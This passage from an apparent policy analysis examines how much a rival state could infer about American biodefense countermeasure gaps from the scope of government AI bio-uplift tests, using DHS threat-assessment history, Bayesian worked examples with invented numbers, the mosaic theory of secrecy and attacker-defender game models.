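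The committee also criticised the model's treatment of attackers. The BTRA represented every decision by a terrorist as a chance event with a set probability, much as an engineer might treat the failure of a valve. DHS had based its method on studies of nuclear reactor safety, but terrorists, unlike valves, look for weaknesses to exploit. Suppose the model gives terrorists a 60% chance of choosing Agent A and a 40% chance of choosing Agent B, and the government then buys enough vaccine to protect everyone against A. A real group that heard about the purchase would probably switch to B, but the probability of choosing A in the model would stay at 60% unless somebody changed it.

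The 2006 report also lacked a complete mathematical description of the model, and DHS wrote one only after the committee asked for it. According to a May 2008 letter attached to the department's reply (DHS, 2008), the committee concluded that the department and senior government leaders should discard the 2006 assessment.

DHS kept the BTRA but revised it. Officials told GAO that they had acted on 12 of the 13 recommendations. The 2017 edition introduced models in which attackers choose the strategy that best serves their aims, and it recorded whether each expert's estimate came from official reporting or personal opinion. The department rejected the recommendation to stop assessing probability distributions of outcomes. GAO did not independently check whether the changes addressed the criticisms, so the 2017 edition may still have some of the old faults.

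Work at other institutions points to similar difficulties. Brandt, of Sandia National Laboratories, writes that early efforts to use risk assessment in planning DHS research had trouble representing an intelligent adversary and connecting the results to strategic decisions. In *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that assessments of bioterrorism had usually stressed worst cases and what technology made possible, with little or no attention to what was known about real adversaries' capabilities and plans. The centre accepted that this was partly unavoidable, since intelligence on the subject is scarce.

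The scarcity seems to have lasted. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a biosecurity workshop that specialists had a clearer sense of risk and danger than of any existing threat, and that adversaries' intentions "remain poorly understood". If American priorities rest mostly on what is scientifically possible, a rival who inferred them correctly would learn more about how American scientists think than about what American spies know, and would also adopt any mistakes in the scientists' thinking.

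### From threat scenarios to stockpiles

Purchases of vaccines and drugs are more closely tied to countermeasure gaps than research topics are. The purchasing process also uses material threat assessments. In each one, DHS describes a plausible, high-consequence attack with a single agent and estimates how many people would be exposed and how heavily. The National Research Council committee presumed that these assessments fed into the 2006 BTRA, but DHS did not brief the committee on them.

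The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then uses the exposure figures to calculate how many people might fall ill, go to hospital or die, with and without medical countermeasures. According to GAO, these calculations help HHS set requirements for the countermeasures the government needs to develop and buy. An interagency group that includes the defence, homeland security and agriculture departments advises the health secretary on priorities and on how to develop, acquire, stockpile and distribute countermeasures.

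Suppose a scenario exposes 100,000 people to Agent A. Without treatment, 20,000 would die; with a drug given in time, only 5,000 would. The case for buying the drug is that it would save 15,000 lives, and the number of people exposed suggests a requirement of about 100,000 courses of treatment. If the stockpile already holds 40,000 courses, the shortfall is 60,000. A rival with a weapons programme would want to know the shortfall more than anything in the research plan, but would need both the requirement and the size of the stockpile to calculate it.

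A purchase by itself is more ambiguous. It shows the government took a threat seriously enough to pay for protection, but also that the protection is on its way. If the government buys nothing against Agent D, it may think D is harmless, it may have bought enough years ago, or no company may be able to make an effective product. Only in the last case would buying nothing point to a gap.

Governments have sometimes funded biodefense before finishing a threat assessment. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, notes that HHS's biodefense research programme began in 2002, about four years before DHS finished the first BTRA. Most of the new biodefense money went to medical countermeasures through HHS. Officials had quickly settled the criteria for the top agents on HHS's list: how easily an agent spreads, how many people it kills,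 whether it might cause panic, and whether hospitals need special preparation for it. Okutani describes the threat assessment as driving the funding for countermeasures, but much of the early spending followed this public list. A rival who studied that spending would therefore have learned little about secret intelligence.

### What had changed by 2026

GAO's description is now nine years old, and an analyst can't assume that the process still works the same way. In 2017 DHS was planning another edition of the BTRA with better modelling of attacks on agriculture, but the organisations around it have since changed a good deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report from August, says that broader reorganisations broke up parts of DHS and of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that had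 dealt with biological threats. Former officials told the Post that a White House biosecurity team of as many as 30 people had also shrunk after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing".

The main strategy documents have changed less. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged the government to revise its National Biodefense Strategy, which the first Trump administration issued in 2018 and the Biden administration updated in 2022. It also urged the Pentagon to update its 2023 review of its biological defences. An update was already on the way in March, according to *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune,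 2026), an article from the Pentagon's threat reduction agency.

GAO's account doesn't show whether any of these processes influences the choice of AI tests, because GAO finished it before governments began testing chatbots for biological misuse. The Post reported that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, but those briefings don't show that officials use a threat assessment to choose what a government test covers. Priorities from a document like the BTRA could reach test designers through the TRAINS task force, which includes DHS, but that is only a reasonable guess.

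The staff cuts could also make a test's scope less informative about the state's priorities. A test designer who can consult thirty biosecurity specialists may receive a carefully considered list of priorities. Without that advice, the designer will probably rely more on contractors, published lists and existing questions, and a rival who studied the test would mostly be studying those.

### What governments publish and what they keep secret

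The most accessible documents are lists of regulated agents. The United States publishes its list of select agents because laboratories have to know which organisms are specially regulated. Its "Tier 1" agents are those that officials consider most open to deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or other catastrophic effects. GAO found that NBACC's research generally concentrated on this tier, so anyone with the public list had a fair idea of what the laboratory worked on.

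The ranking within such lists is much more sensitive. Okutani explains that DHS drew up its own list for the first BTRA, which ranked 28 agents and was classified because it drew on intelligence. Even so, the general shape of a secret ranking can become public without the ranking itself. Okutani reports that about six agents stood well above the rest.

A new American policy on dangerous research considers the possible consequences of an experiment "rather than a limited list of pathogens", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a digest from July 2026. Some scientists told the Post that the policy was too vague. A rule about consequences would be less useful to a foreign analyst than a list, because it need not name any agents.

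National strategies are public too, but they are broad. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks together. Faster outbreak detection, for example, would help against all three, so a promise to provide it reveals little about which threat worries officials most.

Budgets give more detail, though mostly about departments and programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) puts the Department of Homeland Security's request for the 2027 financial year at $118.39 billion. A programme the size of NBACC's threat studies in 2016 would be less than 0.01% of that, so the total would not show whether it had grown or shrunk. Plans for large purchases are hard to conceal entirely, because legislators have to approve the money and companies have to know what to offer.

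Procurement notices can show how an assessment leads to research. Defense Daily's *DHS S&T Issues RFI for Biological Threat Assessment Program* reports on a public request for information about research on biological threats, which built on an earlier analysis of gaps in the BTRA. The government thus told potential contractors that it had found gaps and wanted help with them. Such a notice reveals more if it describes the gaps than if it leaves the details for a later, restricted document.

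Audits and scientific reviews are probably the best public guide to how the system works. GAO reports how many agents and scenarios the 2017 BTRA included, how many knowledge gaps officials were working on, and how they chose among them, but not the ranking. The National Academies printed a chart in the style of the BTRA's main results using invented data, which shows what kind of answer the model produces without revealing anything about a real agent. In its technical reply, DHS (2008) notes that it received a draft of the review for a formal security review, which gave the government a chance to object to the contents beforehand.

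Okutani reports that most of NBACC's work was unclassified, although an early plan would have classified all of it. Some projects were secret from the start because they used intelligence, and the government could classify others later if the results exposed a serious vulnerability. This rule is sensible, but if the laboratory announces a study and then publishes nothing more, a rival might suspect that it found a serious vulnerability. Usually there would be a more ordinary explanation, since many studies fail, run late or produce results that no journal wants.

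The government can also fix a weakness without explaining why. In a case Okutani describes, researchers identified a threat to the water supply that a small change in technical standards could remove. They told the responsible department, which could revise the standards without making the reason public. An outsider reading the new standards would have had no particular reason to connect them with terrorism.

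The Army made a similar division between open and secret work during the Cold War. In its 1989 report on its biological defence research, which Okutani quotes, it declared all the work unclassified, but detailed threat analyses from intelligence agencies remained secret, and results that affected national security could be classified. Scientists could therefore publish and work with foreign colleagues without revealing the full reasons for choosing their subjects. The government did not always keep to this division, and in 2001 journalists revealed projects it had kept secret.

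The public documents describe the American process well and name most of the agents that might matter, but they leave out the ranking of those agents, the intelligence behind it and the comparison of needs with stocks. A leaked test scope would be most useful to a rival if it helped fill one of these gaps.

### Britain and China

Britain's public record on strategy is more up to date. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni, an American critic of his own country's approach, praises the 2023 British strategy for its clear language and achievable objectives. In July 2026 the government released an implementation report covering the previous twelve months. Regular reports let parliament and the public check whether ministers are keeping their promises. They also let foreign analysts compare successive editions to see where work has sped up or stalled.

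The British strategy concerns capabilities, which limits what such a comparison can reveal. A summary in Homeland Security Newswire describes its aims as understanding, detecting, preventing and responding to biological risks. Progress on detection, for instance, need not reveal which agent the detectors are meant to find. The AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, so a rival would also need to know how far the institute's testers draw on defence and intelligence officials' assessments before treating a test as evidence of what those officials think.

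Shanghai AI Lab's assessment is a poor substitute for official Chinese documents on biodefense, since it largely borrows a British think tank's view of the threat. To interpret a Chinese uplift test as they might an American one, Western analysts would need an official account, like the one GAO gave, of who assesses threats in China, who chooses the research, and whether either group has a say in testing AI models. Without one, they would have to guess both the state's priorities and how the test relates to them.

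## How much can a rival infer from the scope alone?

A test's scope can make a countermeasure gap seem more or less likely, but it cannot prove that one exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how differently a state with the gap and a state without it would have designed the test. If both would have tested the same agents, a rival who obtains the list learns nothing about gaps from it, even if the list was secret.

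Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, expresses this idea mathematically. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick describes the agency's Cold War research on the rule. He thought it was best suited to warning of attack, where analysts have to weigh competing hypotheses using scattered evidence. A rival trying to infer a gap from a test has a similar problem.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

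Zlotnick writes the rule as R = P × L, where P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the new evidence and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If an army is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to invade as when it is not, L is 2, and news of the move doubles the odds of an invasion.

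For a test's scope, let G mean that the state has a countermeasure gap in category X, and T that it tests X. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

P(G | T) = P(T | G) P(G) / [P(T | G) P(G) + P(T | not G) P(not G)],

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a rival starts with a 30% chance that X is a gap. It thinks the state would test X with probability 0.8 if there were a gap and 0.5 if there were none.

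Out of 1,000 states in this position, 300 would have a gap, and 240 of those would test X. Of the 700 without a gap, 350 would test X. So 240 of the 590 states that test X have a gap (41%), compared with 60 of the 410 that don't test it (15%). Seeing the test therefore raises the rival's estimate from 30% to 41%, and seeing no test lowers it to 15%. The odds version also gives 41%, since odds of 3 to 7 multiplied by 1.6 come to about 0.69 to 1.

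The result changes a great deal with how common the choice is:

| Choice of X | Probability of testing X with a gap | Probability without a gap | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a gap if the state tests X | Chance of a gap if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Common | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% | 15% |
| Unusual | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% | 21% |

A standard item reveals little because a state would include it whether or not it had a gap, while an odd item reveals much more because few states without a gap would have thought of it. But odd items are rare. In the unusual case, only 155 of the 1,000 imaginary states test X, so the rival will usually not find X in the scope and will lower its estimate of the chance of a gap to 21%.

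The 77% also depends heavily on the rival's guess at how likely states without a gap are to test X. If that probability is 0.15 rather than 0.05, the answer drops to 53%, and if it is 0.02, the answer rises to 90%. Few governments run these tests, so the rival has hardly any cases to estimate this probability from. The starting estimate matters just as much. A rival who began at 5% would reach only 30% after seeing the same test.

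CIA critics of the method complained that analysts would never agree on such figures. Its supporters answered, according to Zlotnick, that analysts disagree just as much when they write "probably" and "possibly", but less openly. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which applies the rule to real cases, reports many limitations and describes its study of the Middle East as less satisfying than the other two. Here, the rule is probably more useful for showing which guesses matter than for producing a reliable figure.

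An unusual item may also be the hardest for a rival to believe. Zlotnick notes that analysts judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already find its message plausible, and gives the example of Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana in 1962. A foreign analyst who thinks category X is far-fetched may dismiss it as a typo or planted disinformation, and so ignore the most informative line in the document.

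### Several causes of the same test

The 0.5 probability that a state without a gap would test X is an average over several kinds of state. Some fear X although they have plenty of vaccine against it. Others have no particular fear of X but test it to find out how much a model would help with it. Suppose the rival divides its 70% chance of no gap into 20% for a state that fears X but has good defences, 15% for one that doesn't know how much a model would help, and 35% for one that fits neither description. Suppose also that the state would test X with probability 0.8 if it had a gap or belonged to either of the first two groups, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The average for a state without a gap is still 0.5.

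After seeing the test, the rival should put the chance of a gap at 41%, fear with good defences at 27%, ignorance at 20% and none of these at 12%. It can be fairly confident that the state has some reason to care about X. But the test fits a gap and fear with good defences equally well, so a gap is still one and a half times as likely as fear with good defences, as it was before the test.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), recommends listing all the hypotheses in a table and discarding any evidence that fits every one of them. It compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little idea of the illness. The chapter warns that analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation, find that the evidence agrees with it, and stop. A rival who hopes to find a gap in a state's biodefenses is especially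 likely to make this mistake, because nearly everything in a test's scope is consistent with a gap.

Practical constraints weaken the inference further, because they affect states with and without gaps alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with model paragraphs from an imaginary developer. In one, the developer concedes that its questions do not specifically include pathogens with a history as weapons, but considers the questions informative anyway. In another, it concedes that about 30% of a test concerns a narrow group of laboratory techniques that most attackers would probably not need. These paragraphs are meant as examples of good reporting, so a rival should expect even a careful test to contain much that has little to do with the threat that prompted it.

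Cost and safety also limit human trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares studies that include two laboratory trials, one with 8 participants and another with 10. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers tested a draft protocol with volunteers to see where problems would arise. They concluded that uplift studies should describe how an AI system changes people's work instead of pursuing statistical power. A tester who took that advice would probably favour tasks that are easy to observe, regardless of the state's threat assessment.

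Testing time can also be short. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. In a week, a tester can do little more than run the evaluations it already has.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* points out that companies often decide what tests cover, even when outside evaluators do the work. If a government relies on such tests, their scope may reflect what a company's lawyers and safety staff thought sensible. A government's own tests may also include ideas from outside organizations. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions that the non-profit briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards. If a government test later included an item from a SecureBio benchmark, a rival might wrongly attribute the idea to the government.

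The choice of tests also depends on what models can do. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed question sets, although its results on longer tasks for AI agents were less conclusive. By June, OpenAI's next flagship was setting new highs on some benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Scores this high give testers a reason to move to harder tasks, regardless of what the state fears.

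These constraints can shrink the likelihood ratio considerably. Suppose that half the time they determine whether the state tests X, and in those cases it does so with probability 0.6 whether or not it has a gap. The other half of the time, the original figures of 0.8 and 0.5 apply. Overall, the state tests X with probability 0.7 if it has a gap and 0.55 if it does not. Seeing the test now raises the rival's estimate from 30% to only 35%.

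The evidence also loses value over time because, as Zlotnick observes, governments reconsider their decisions. A test may speed this up, since officials who learn that models help in one category have a reason to buy a drug or a detector for it. If there is a one-in-four chance that the state has closed the gap since it designed the test, and no new gap has opened, the 41% falls to about 31%. An old scope may therefore direct a rival to one of the state's better-defended categories.

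### What an omission means

Heuer cites the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark, and advises analysts to ask why they are not seeing something they would expect to see. It may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. When a test's scope omits an item, the explanations that matter most to a rival are that the state is confident about it, has neglected it or is keeping it secret.

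In the earlier example, the omission of X lowered the estimated chance of a gap from 30% to 15%. That result assumed that a state with a gap would be more likely to test X and that the rival would see any such test. Either assumption could be wrong. A state that has never thought about X probably won't prepare for it or test it. If a state does know about its gap, it may test X but leave the test out of the published summary.

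Suppose nearly every state tests Agent D, and 90% of states without a gap list it in their summaries. If only 5% of states with a gap leave it out, its absence lowers a rival's estimate of the chance of a gap from 30% to 18%. If 30% of them leave it out, because nobody there has considered D or because a reviewer has removed it, its absence raises the estimate to 56%. Unless the rival knows how the state edits its summaries, it cannot tell whether the omission should make it more or less suspicious.

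Specialists face this difficulty with China. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the March workshop at Lawrence Livermore, where participants discussed a 2020 Chinese defence paper. In it, China said it had no interest in offensive biological weapons and stressed defence against attacks, particularly on its food supply. China has said nothing publicly about biological weapons since. The participants thought this silence could plausibly mean either that China had a new secret programme or that its priorities had not changed.

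They were more willing to interpret an American omission. Neither the National Security Strategy nor the National Defense Strategy of 2025 mentions biological threats, although earlier editions since the Covid-19 pandemic did. Participants argued that this reflected general agreement that the existing biodefense strategies were still sound. Yet the summary also lists biosecurity institutions that the government has stood down and describes policy as "moving in an entirely different direction". Both accounts could be true if the old strategies remain in force while fewer people carry them out. A foreign analyst with only the two 2025 documents could not tell what the omission meant.

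Tests that a rival cannot see may cover much of what looks missing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. That total covers all subjects, not just biology. The agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments, so an agent missing from one American test may appear in another.

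### Changes over time and combined evidence

Two editions of a test are more useful to a rival than one. If the contractor, budget and volunteer pool stayed the same, they don't readily explain why X appears only in the second edition. Suppose the rival starts with a 30% estimate that the state has a gap, and the state would add X with a probability of 30% if it had a gap and 5% if it didn't. Seeing the addition raises the rival's estimate to 72%.

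A government may also add X to its tests because models have recently become good at it. A rival can check this by looking at other testers. If several companies and the British institute add X in the same few months, the most likely cause is the change in the models. If one government adds it alone, the rival has more reason to look for a cause within that government, though the cause might just be a new contractor or a persuasive adviser.

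Several independent tests can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick remarks that evidence seldom settles a question and usually just makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If three agencies independently test X, and each test has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, the chance of a gap rises from 30% to 41%, then 52%, then 64%. But if the second and third agencies copied their lists from the first, the chance stays at 41%. Biological tests have many shared sources, such as published lists, SecureBio's questions and the Frontier Model Forum's description of attack stages, so a rival who treats every test as new evidence will become too confident.

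Under the "mosaic" theory in American secrecy law, pieces of information with little value separately may become significant together. According to Just Security, the government uses the theory to classify documents and to refuse public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials have invoked it more often since the attacks of 11 September 2001. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* traces the usual wording to the Supreme Court case CIA v. Sims: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view.

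Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the mosaic theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but observes that governments usually use it as an argument. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that it can justify withholding whatever officials deem dangerous. He has a point, because almost any fact might matter to someone who already knows certain other facts, and a court cannot easily test a claim about what an unnamed adversary may already know.

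An official who wants to withhold a test's scope could use likelihood ratios to make the case more precise, by naming the other document a rival would combine it with and estimating roughly how far the pair would move the odds. Suppose a rival knows from budgets that a state is buying nothing against Agent D. The rival sees a 50% chance that officials consider D harmless, a 30% chance that they stockpiled enough countermeasures years ago, and a 20% chance that no company can make an effective product. Suppose also that the state would have a 10% chance of testing D if officials thought it harmless and a 60% chance otherwise. If the rival then learns that a test covers D, the chance that no effective product exists rises from 20% to 34%.

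The mosaic argument has some force here. The innocent explanation for buying nothing was that officials think D harmless, and the test makes that much less likely. Even so, a full warehouse is now the most likely explanation, with a probability of 51%. To tell a full warehouse from a missing product, the rival would need information about the stockpile, which another ten test scopes might not provide.

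Knowing how officials chose what to test can help a rival more than seeing a longer list. If officials tested mainly the categories for which they had no good countermeasure, the state might test category X with probability 0.9 if it had a gap there and 0.1 if it had none. Seeing the test would then raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a gap from about 30% to 79%. If officials instead used something like the Department of Homeland Security's formula for choosing laboratory research, which favours dangerous agents with poor data, the rival would mostly learn from the same list where the data were poor. Two governments could therefore reveal quite different things by publishing identical scopes, and a rival who assumed the wrong rule could confidently mistake poor data for a missing countermeasure.

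### What scope adds to public documents

A sceptic could argue that a rival would learn little from the scope of the tests, because the United States already publishes so much, including its list of select agents and the countries that worry it. Buchanan and colleagues report that workshop participants drew on public documents, including the State Department's arms control compliance reports and the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, when they named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries almost certainly able to make biological weapons.

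A capable adversary may not need the scope even as a source of technical ideas. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, which covers eleven biosecurity experts' views on managing dangerous information, one expert argues that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology is probably able to understand the relevant literature, while somebody without the skills would struggle to use a new idea anyway.

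Bayes' rule makes the sceptic's argument more precise. A rival's starting estimate already includes what it has learned from public documents, so the scope of the tests should change that estimate only if it adds new information. If a state tested exactly the agents on its public list, a rival would learn nothing new from the choice of agents.

Some of the newer worries are public too. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) discussed the possibility that AI agents coordinating several specialised biological tools could make biological capabilities more accessible to malicious actors. A government that added such agents to its tests this autumn would reveal very little, because the association of the largest developers had already raised the subject.

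But public documents omit some of what officials worry about. Another of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed complains that companies screening DNA orders receive only some of the sequences the government believes may be dangerous. A third explains that people on government contracts who discover a new vulnerability may have to classify it. If testers in a body like the TRAINS task force know about such worries, a test could be the first unclassified document to contain hints of them.

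That hint might matter even without technical detail. One expert recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets, and would be cautious about sharing threat models and even some broad categories of information. A test's scope consists largely of both. The comparison is limited because the bomb's possibility was a major fact that few people knew, while most items in an uplift test are probably familiar to any government with a biodefense laboratory. The comparison is most apt when a test includes a category that outside scientists have not discussed.

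Such categories may become more common. Many participants at the Livermore workshop considered screening against lists of known agents outdated, because modified or previously unknown organisms would not appear on them. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, existing federal rules for reviewing risky research concentrate on select agents, while the centre has to decide what to disclose about a wider range of hazards. As testers move beyond the public lists, a leaked scope will contain more that a rival could not have guessed from those lists.

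The assumed attacker may be the most useful addition. McCaslin and colleagues' imaginary developer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make an agent from the Tier 1 list. A national strategy doesn't need such figures, but a test designer has to choose something like them. If a government used its own intelligence to set them, they would show roughly what officials think an attack would cost and how much training it would take, which a list of agents doesn't show.

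Here too, a figure is informative only if the government did not copy it. The proposed standard calls for developers to state the type of actor, the means of misuse and the AI capability of concern for each test. If most developers do so, governments will have many attacker profiles to copy. A copied profile, such as a novice with $15,000, would show what had become conventional in the industry. A departure from that convention, such as a budget ten times larger, would reveal more about the government's priorities.

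On present evidence, the sceptic is probably right about most of an American test. A careful reader would learn little from its familiar agents and novice attackers, and least about gaps in countermeasures. A rival could learn more from the few items that appear on no public list, and from any attacker profile whose resources the government worked out for itself. Scope is also more revealing when a state publishes less. Because China has been silent on biological weapons since 2020, American analysts could learn more from the scope of an official Chinese test than Beijing would from an American one, provided they could establish that the Chinese government itself had chosen what to test.

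## When does a state gain by hiding what it tests?

A government that expects a rival to study its tests can hide them, test the same things regardless of its secret assessments, or publish them in the hope of deterring an attack. Game theorists have studied a similar choice in a simpler setting, where a defender divides money among possible terrorist targets. In several of their models, the defender does better by being open unless it knows something about its own weaknesses that the attacker doesn't.

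### Powell's dilemma

In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who spends money on protecting sites while an attacker watches and then decides where to strike. The defender knows more than the attacker about how vulnerable the sites are. Spending more on a very weak site reduces the damage if the attacker strikes there, but it may show the attacker that the site is weak and so make a strike more likely.

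Powell found that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to protect a weak site when an extra dollar prevents no more damage there than at a strong one. The defender then does best by pooling, which means spending the same way whatever it knows, so that the attacker learns nothing from the spending. If an extra dollar prevents more damage at weaker sites, it may be better to spend it there even though this could reveal the weakness.

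A defender pools if it would set the same budget wherever its weaknesses were. It can then make the budget public without revealing those weaknesses. A state would pool in this sense if it tested AI models on the same agents and attack steps whatever its secret threat assessment contained.

### An example with two categories

Suppose a state has defences against two categories of agent, A and B, and is weak in one of them. The state knows which one, but the attacker thinks A and B are equally likely. The state can afford extra spending on only one category. An attack in the weak category causes a loss of 10 without extra spending there and 9 with it. In the strong category, the losses are 4 and 2. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The state fixes its policy in advance, and the attacker knows what it is.

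If the state's policy is to spend openly on the weak category, the attacker can identify that category from the spending. The state loses 9 if the attacker strikes the defended weak category and 4 if the attacker strikes the undefended strong one, so the attacker chooses the weak category.

If the state always spends on A, the attacker can't tell from the spending which category is weak. The state would lose an average of (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 from a strike on A and (10 + 4)/2 = 7 from a strike on B, so the attacker strikes B.

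If the state's policy is to spend secretly on the weak category, the attacker knows the policy but can't see which category got the money. A strike on either category then causes the state an average loss of (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5.

Now suppose extra spending reduces the loss in the weak category to 5 instead of 9. The table compares the two cases.

| Policy | Average loss if defending the weak category cuts its loss from 10 to 9 | Average loss if it cuts the loss from 10 to 5 |
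|---|---|---|
| Spend openly on the weak category | 9 | 5 |
| Always spend on the same category | 7 | 7 |
| Spend secretly on the weak category | 6.5 | 4.5 |

In the first case, extra spending prevents a loss of 1 in the weak category and 2 in the strong one. The weak category is therefore harder to protect at the margin, and always spending on the same category is better than openly spending on the weak one, in line with Powell's result. In the second case, extra spending prevents a loss of 5 in the weak category, so the state should spend there even if the attacker is watching. Secrecy gives the lowest loss of the three policies in both cases, but its advantage over open spending on the weak category falls from 2.5 in the first case to 0.5 in the second.

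Even with perfect secrecy, a state sometimes does better by spending on the strong category than on the weak one. In the first case, it could reduce its average loss to 6 by spending secretly on the strong category, where the money prevents more damage.

The example differs from Powell's model because the state can't change its policy once it learns which category is weak. If it could, it might be tempted to break the policy. A state known for spending openly on its weak category could spend on the strong one instead, and an attacker who was fooled would do only 2 of damage. A state that always spent on A would regret that rule whenever B was weak, because the attacker would strike B and do 10 of damage, and openly moving the money to B would limit the damage to at most 9. An attacker who suspected that the state might depart from its policy would no longer assume that its spending followed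 that policy. In practice, a state might commit itself through a long contract or a published testing standard, but ministers can usually find a way around either.

### When openness pays

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model in which the defender prefers to reveal its spending. The attacker already knows how much the defender values each target, while the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. The defender could choose the same spending in public as it would in secret, so openness can't leave it worse off, and announcing the spending may steer the attacker towards a less damaging target. This argument doesn't apply to Powell's problem, because there the spending also reveals a hidden weakness.

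Openness may also prevent an attack altogether. In Bier's model, the attacker strikes a target only if its value to the attacker, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds what the attacker would lose by attacking. Those losses may include damage from retaliation or lost foreign aid. Suppose a target is worth 20 to an attacker who would lose 5 by attacking. If the attack has a 40% chance of success, its expected value is 8, so the attacker strikes. A new defence that cuts the chance to 20% lowers the expected value to 4, which is too little to justify an attack, but an attacker who hasn't heard about the defence will still strike.

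Bier also gives reasons for secrecy. Governments hide which flights carry air marshals because they can't split a marshal between planes and can't afford one for every flight. Secrecy may also help if the attacker wants to hit whatever the defender values most but doesn't know what that is, since visible spending would reveal it. A defender who has protected the wrong targets might also want to hide the mistake. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, cites a related finding by Bernhardt and Polborn that a country which values its targets about equally should conceal its defences and distribute them at random.

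*Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews why a defender might hide or misrepresent its spending. Their earlier models suggest that a defender without private information should tell the truth, while one with private information may do better by staying silent or lying. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this work to repeated encounters. In each period, the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and longer-lasting ones, then announces the choice truthfully, says nothing or lies. In their main examples, telling the truth costs the least and lying costs the most, so a defender who stays silent or lies must expect to gain from it.

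In one example, the defender may be weak or strong, and a strong defender's patrols are twice as effective. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. When the defender relies on patrols, an attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one, so the attacker's expected gain before costs is about 6.7 against a weak defender and 4 against a strong one. The attacker always strikes if an attack costs 2 and never does if it costs 8, so secrecy would waste money in both cases. If an attack costs 4, a strong defender stays silent at first to set itself apart from a weak one and deter later attacks. If an attack costs 6, a weak defender copies this silence a third of the time, and the attacker strikes silent defenders 85% of the time.

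A rival would therefore be unwise to assume that a government that hides its tests must have weak defences. But silence can set a strong defender apart only if the government gives something up by staying silent, and it gives up almost nothing by withholding a list of test topics. So a testing agency's silence is probably much less informative than silence in the model.

In Zhuang and colleagues' model, deception helped the defender when the attacker didn't know the defender's costs. A defender who found patrols expensive could deter the attacker by pretending to invest in them while actually investing in longer-lasting defences. If the attacker could see the previous period's defences, the deception worked for only one period. Zhuang and colleagues mention that deception might also damage a defender's credibility in the long run, but they leave this for future research. Equilibria (outcomes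 in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone) with secrecy or deception were "relatively rare and difficult to obtain" in their model, although secrecy and deception are common in practice. They suspect that the model's assumptions of full rationality and common knowledge are part of the reason.

A defender can also reveal part of what it knows. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a wildlife ranger who can guard one of four pastures against a poacher. Two rhinos graze in separate pastures, either both in the lowlands or both in the mountains, and only the ranger knows which. The poacher gains 2 from an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her trying to kill one, and loses 0.5 on a wasted trip. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher attacks an unguarded rhino.

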